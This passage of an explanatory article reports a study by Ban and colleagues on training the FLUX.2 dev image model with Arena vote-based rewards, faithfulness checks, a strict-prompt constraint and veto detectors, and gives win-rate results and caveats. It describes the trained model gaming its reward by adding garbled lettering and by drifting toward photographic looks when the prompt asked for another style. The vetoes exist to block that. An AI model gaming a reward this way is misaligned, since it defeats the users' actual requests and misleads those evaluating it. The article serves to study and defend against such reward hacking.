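The constraint applies only to prompts that a language model labels as strict. To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, and they agreed with the language model on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5 percent of cases. The language model missed 22 of the 122 prompts that the researchers considered strict, so some users who want nothing added won't get this protection.

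### Vetoes on known tricks

After a first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which the trained model had done badly and found two recurring problems. The model added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it made pictures look more like photographs when the prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each problem. The style detector compares the new picture with the original model's picture for the same prompt, because it is easier to say which of two pictures looks more like a photograph than to judge one alone.

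A detector could simply add points for good behaviour, but the image model might then learn to please the detector. The detectors instead take away points that a trick may have earned. Let $z$ be a picture's preference score after rescaling, so that 0 is the average of the batch, and let $v$ be 1 if a relevant detector finds a trick and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

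Suppose a strict prompt asks for a storybook drawing of a fox on a plain background. One picture looks like a handsome photograph and the other is a modest drawing. The total is the sum of the three parts:

| Picture | Preference | Faithfulness | Constraint | Total without veto | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Drawing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

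Without the veto, the photograph wins and training moves the model further from drawings. With it, the photograph's preference score becomes $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$ and the drawing wins. The drawing gets no bonus for passing. The veto would have left a negative preference score unchanged, so it can't raise a bad picture's score.

Each detector also applies only where it makes sense. Nobody wants the style veto for a prompt that asks for a photograph.

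This protects users from tricks that someone has already noticed. It helps less when a user wants a blurry pizza, because the preference score applies to every prompt and favors a sharp one, and only the checklist can outweigh it. Ban and colleagues didn't test Guo and colleagues' prompts.

### What the combined recipe gained

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 dev, a model with 32 billion parameters, using DiffusionNFT. Two vision-language models then compared its pictures with the original model's for 1,000 prompts from Arena's users. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement:

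| Reward used in training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' mix of rewards | 0.290 | 0.396 |
| Faithfulness alone | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Arena reward alone | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Arena reward and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| The same, with the constraint on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| The same, with the constraint on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.562 |
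| The same, with vetoes | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 0.660 | 0.572 |

Training on five million votes alone brought no clear gain, and GPT-5.4 rated the model worse afterward. In Gemini's ratings, the model's pictures looked as good as before or better, but they followed the prompt less and less as training went on. The first row shows that automatic scores can mislead. Zheng and colleagues' mix had raised even scores left out of training, but here, with a newer base model and real users' prompts, Gemini rated the trained model's pictures below the original's about seven times in ten.

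The measured benefit of the intent gate, which limits the constraint to strict prompts, depends on the judge. The gate added 3.7 percentage points with Gemini but only 0.6 with GPT-5.4, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. When PickScore replaced the Arena reward, the gate added 6.1 and 11.2 points, so it probably has a real benefit.

Vetoes changed why images won but didn't raise the overall win rate. With vetoes, 9 percent of the wins were due to cleaner lettering, compared with 3 percent without. Giving points for passing the detectors worked much worse, with a win rate of 0.526 rather than 0.635, as judged by Gemini. The final gain came from averaging the weights of the models trained with and without vetoes, which tended to fail on different prompts.

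Human voters confirmed the improvement in blind comparisons on Arena's site, where the final FLUX.2 dev scored 1202 and the original scored 1133. With a 69-point lead, the final version should win 60 percent of comparisons against the original, though given the margins of error the true figure is probably between 57 and 62 percent. Ideogram 4, trained with a simpler version of the recipe and an extra reward for lettering, gained about 20 points and reached 1224, the highest score of any open model on Arena's list in early September. When trained with the Arena reward alone, it had won only 27 percent of comparisons against the original Ideogram 4.

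Several things could make these results look better than they are. Ban and colleagues ran each training only once, with a single random seed, so they don't know how much a repeat would differ. Each win rate in the table is for the best of five saved versions, which they chose on the same prompts with the Gemini judge. On 791 prompts from another source, the final model's win rate was 0.601. They also removed one-line prompts with little detail from the training set, and a language model expanded every test prompt before the image models received it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles a short prompt on its own.

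The live vote is the strongest evidence, but it isn't fully independent. All the authors work for Arena, and the training prompts, the votes used to train the reward and the final votes all come from its site. Training on Arena's votes alone could not have produced the result, because the Arena reward failed when used by itself. But the 69-point gain measures how well the model pleases people who vote on Arena, so a designer or film-maker with other needs would have to test it on their own prompts.
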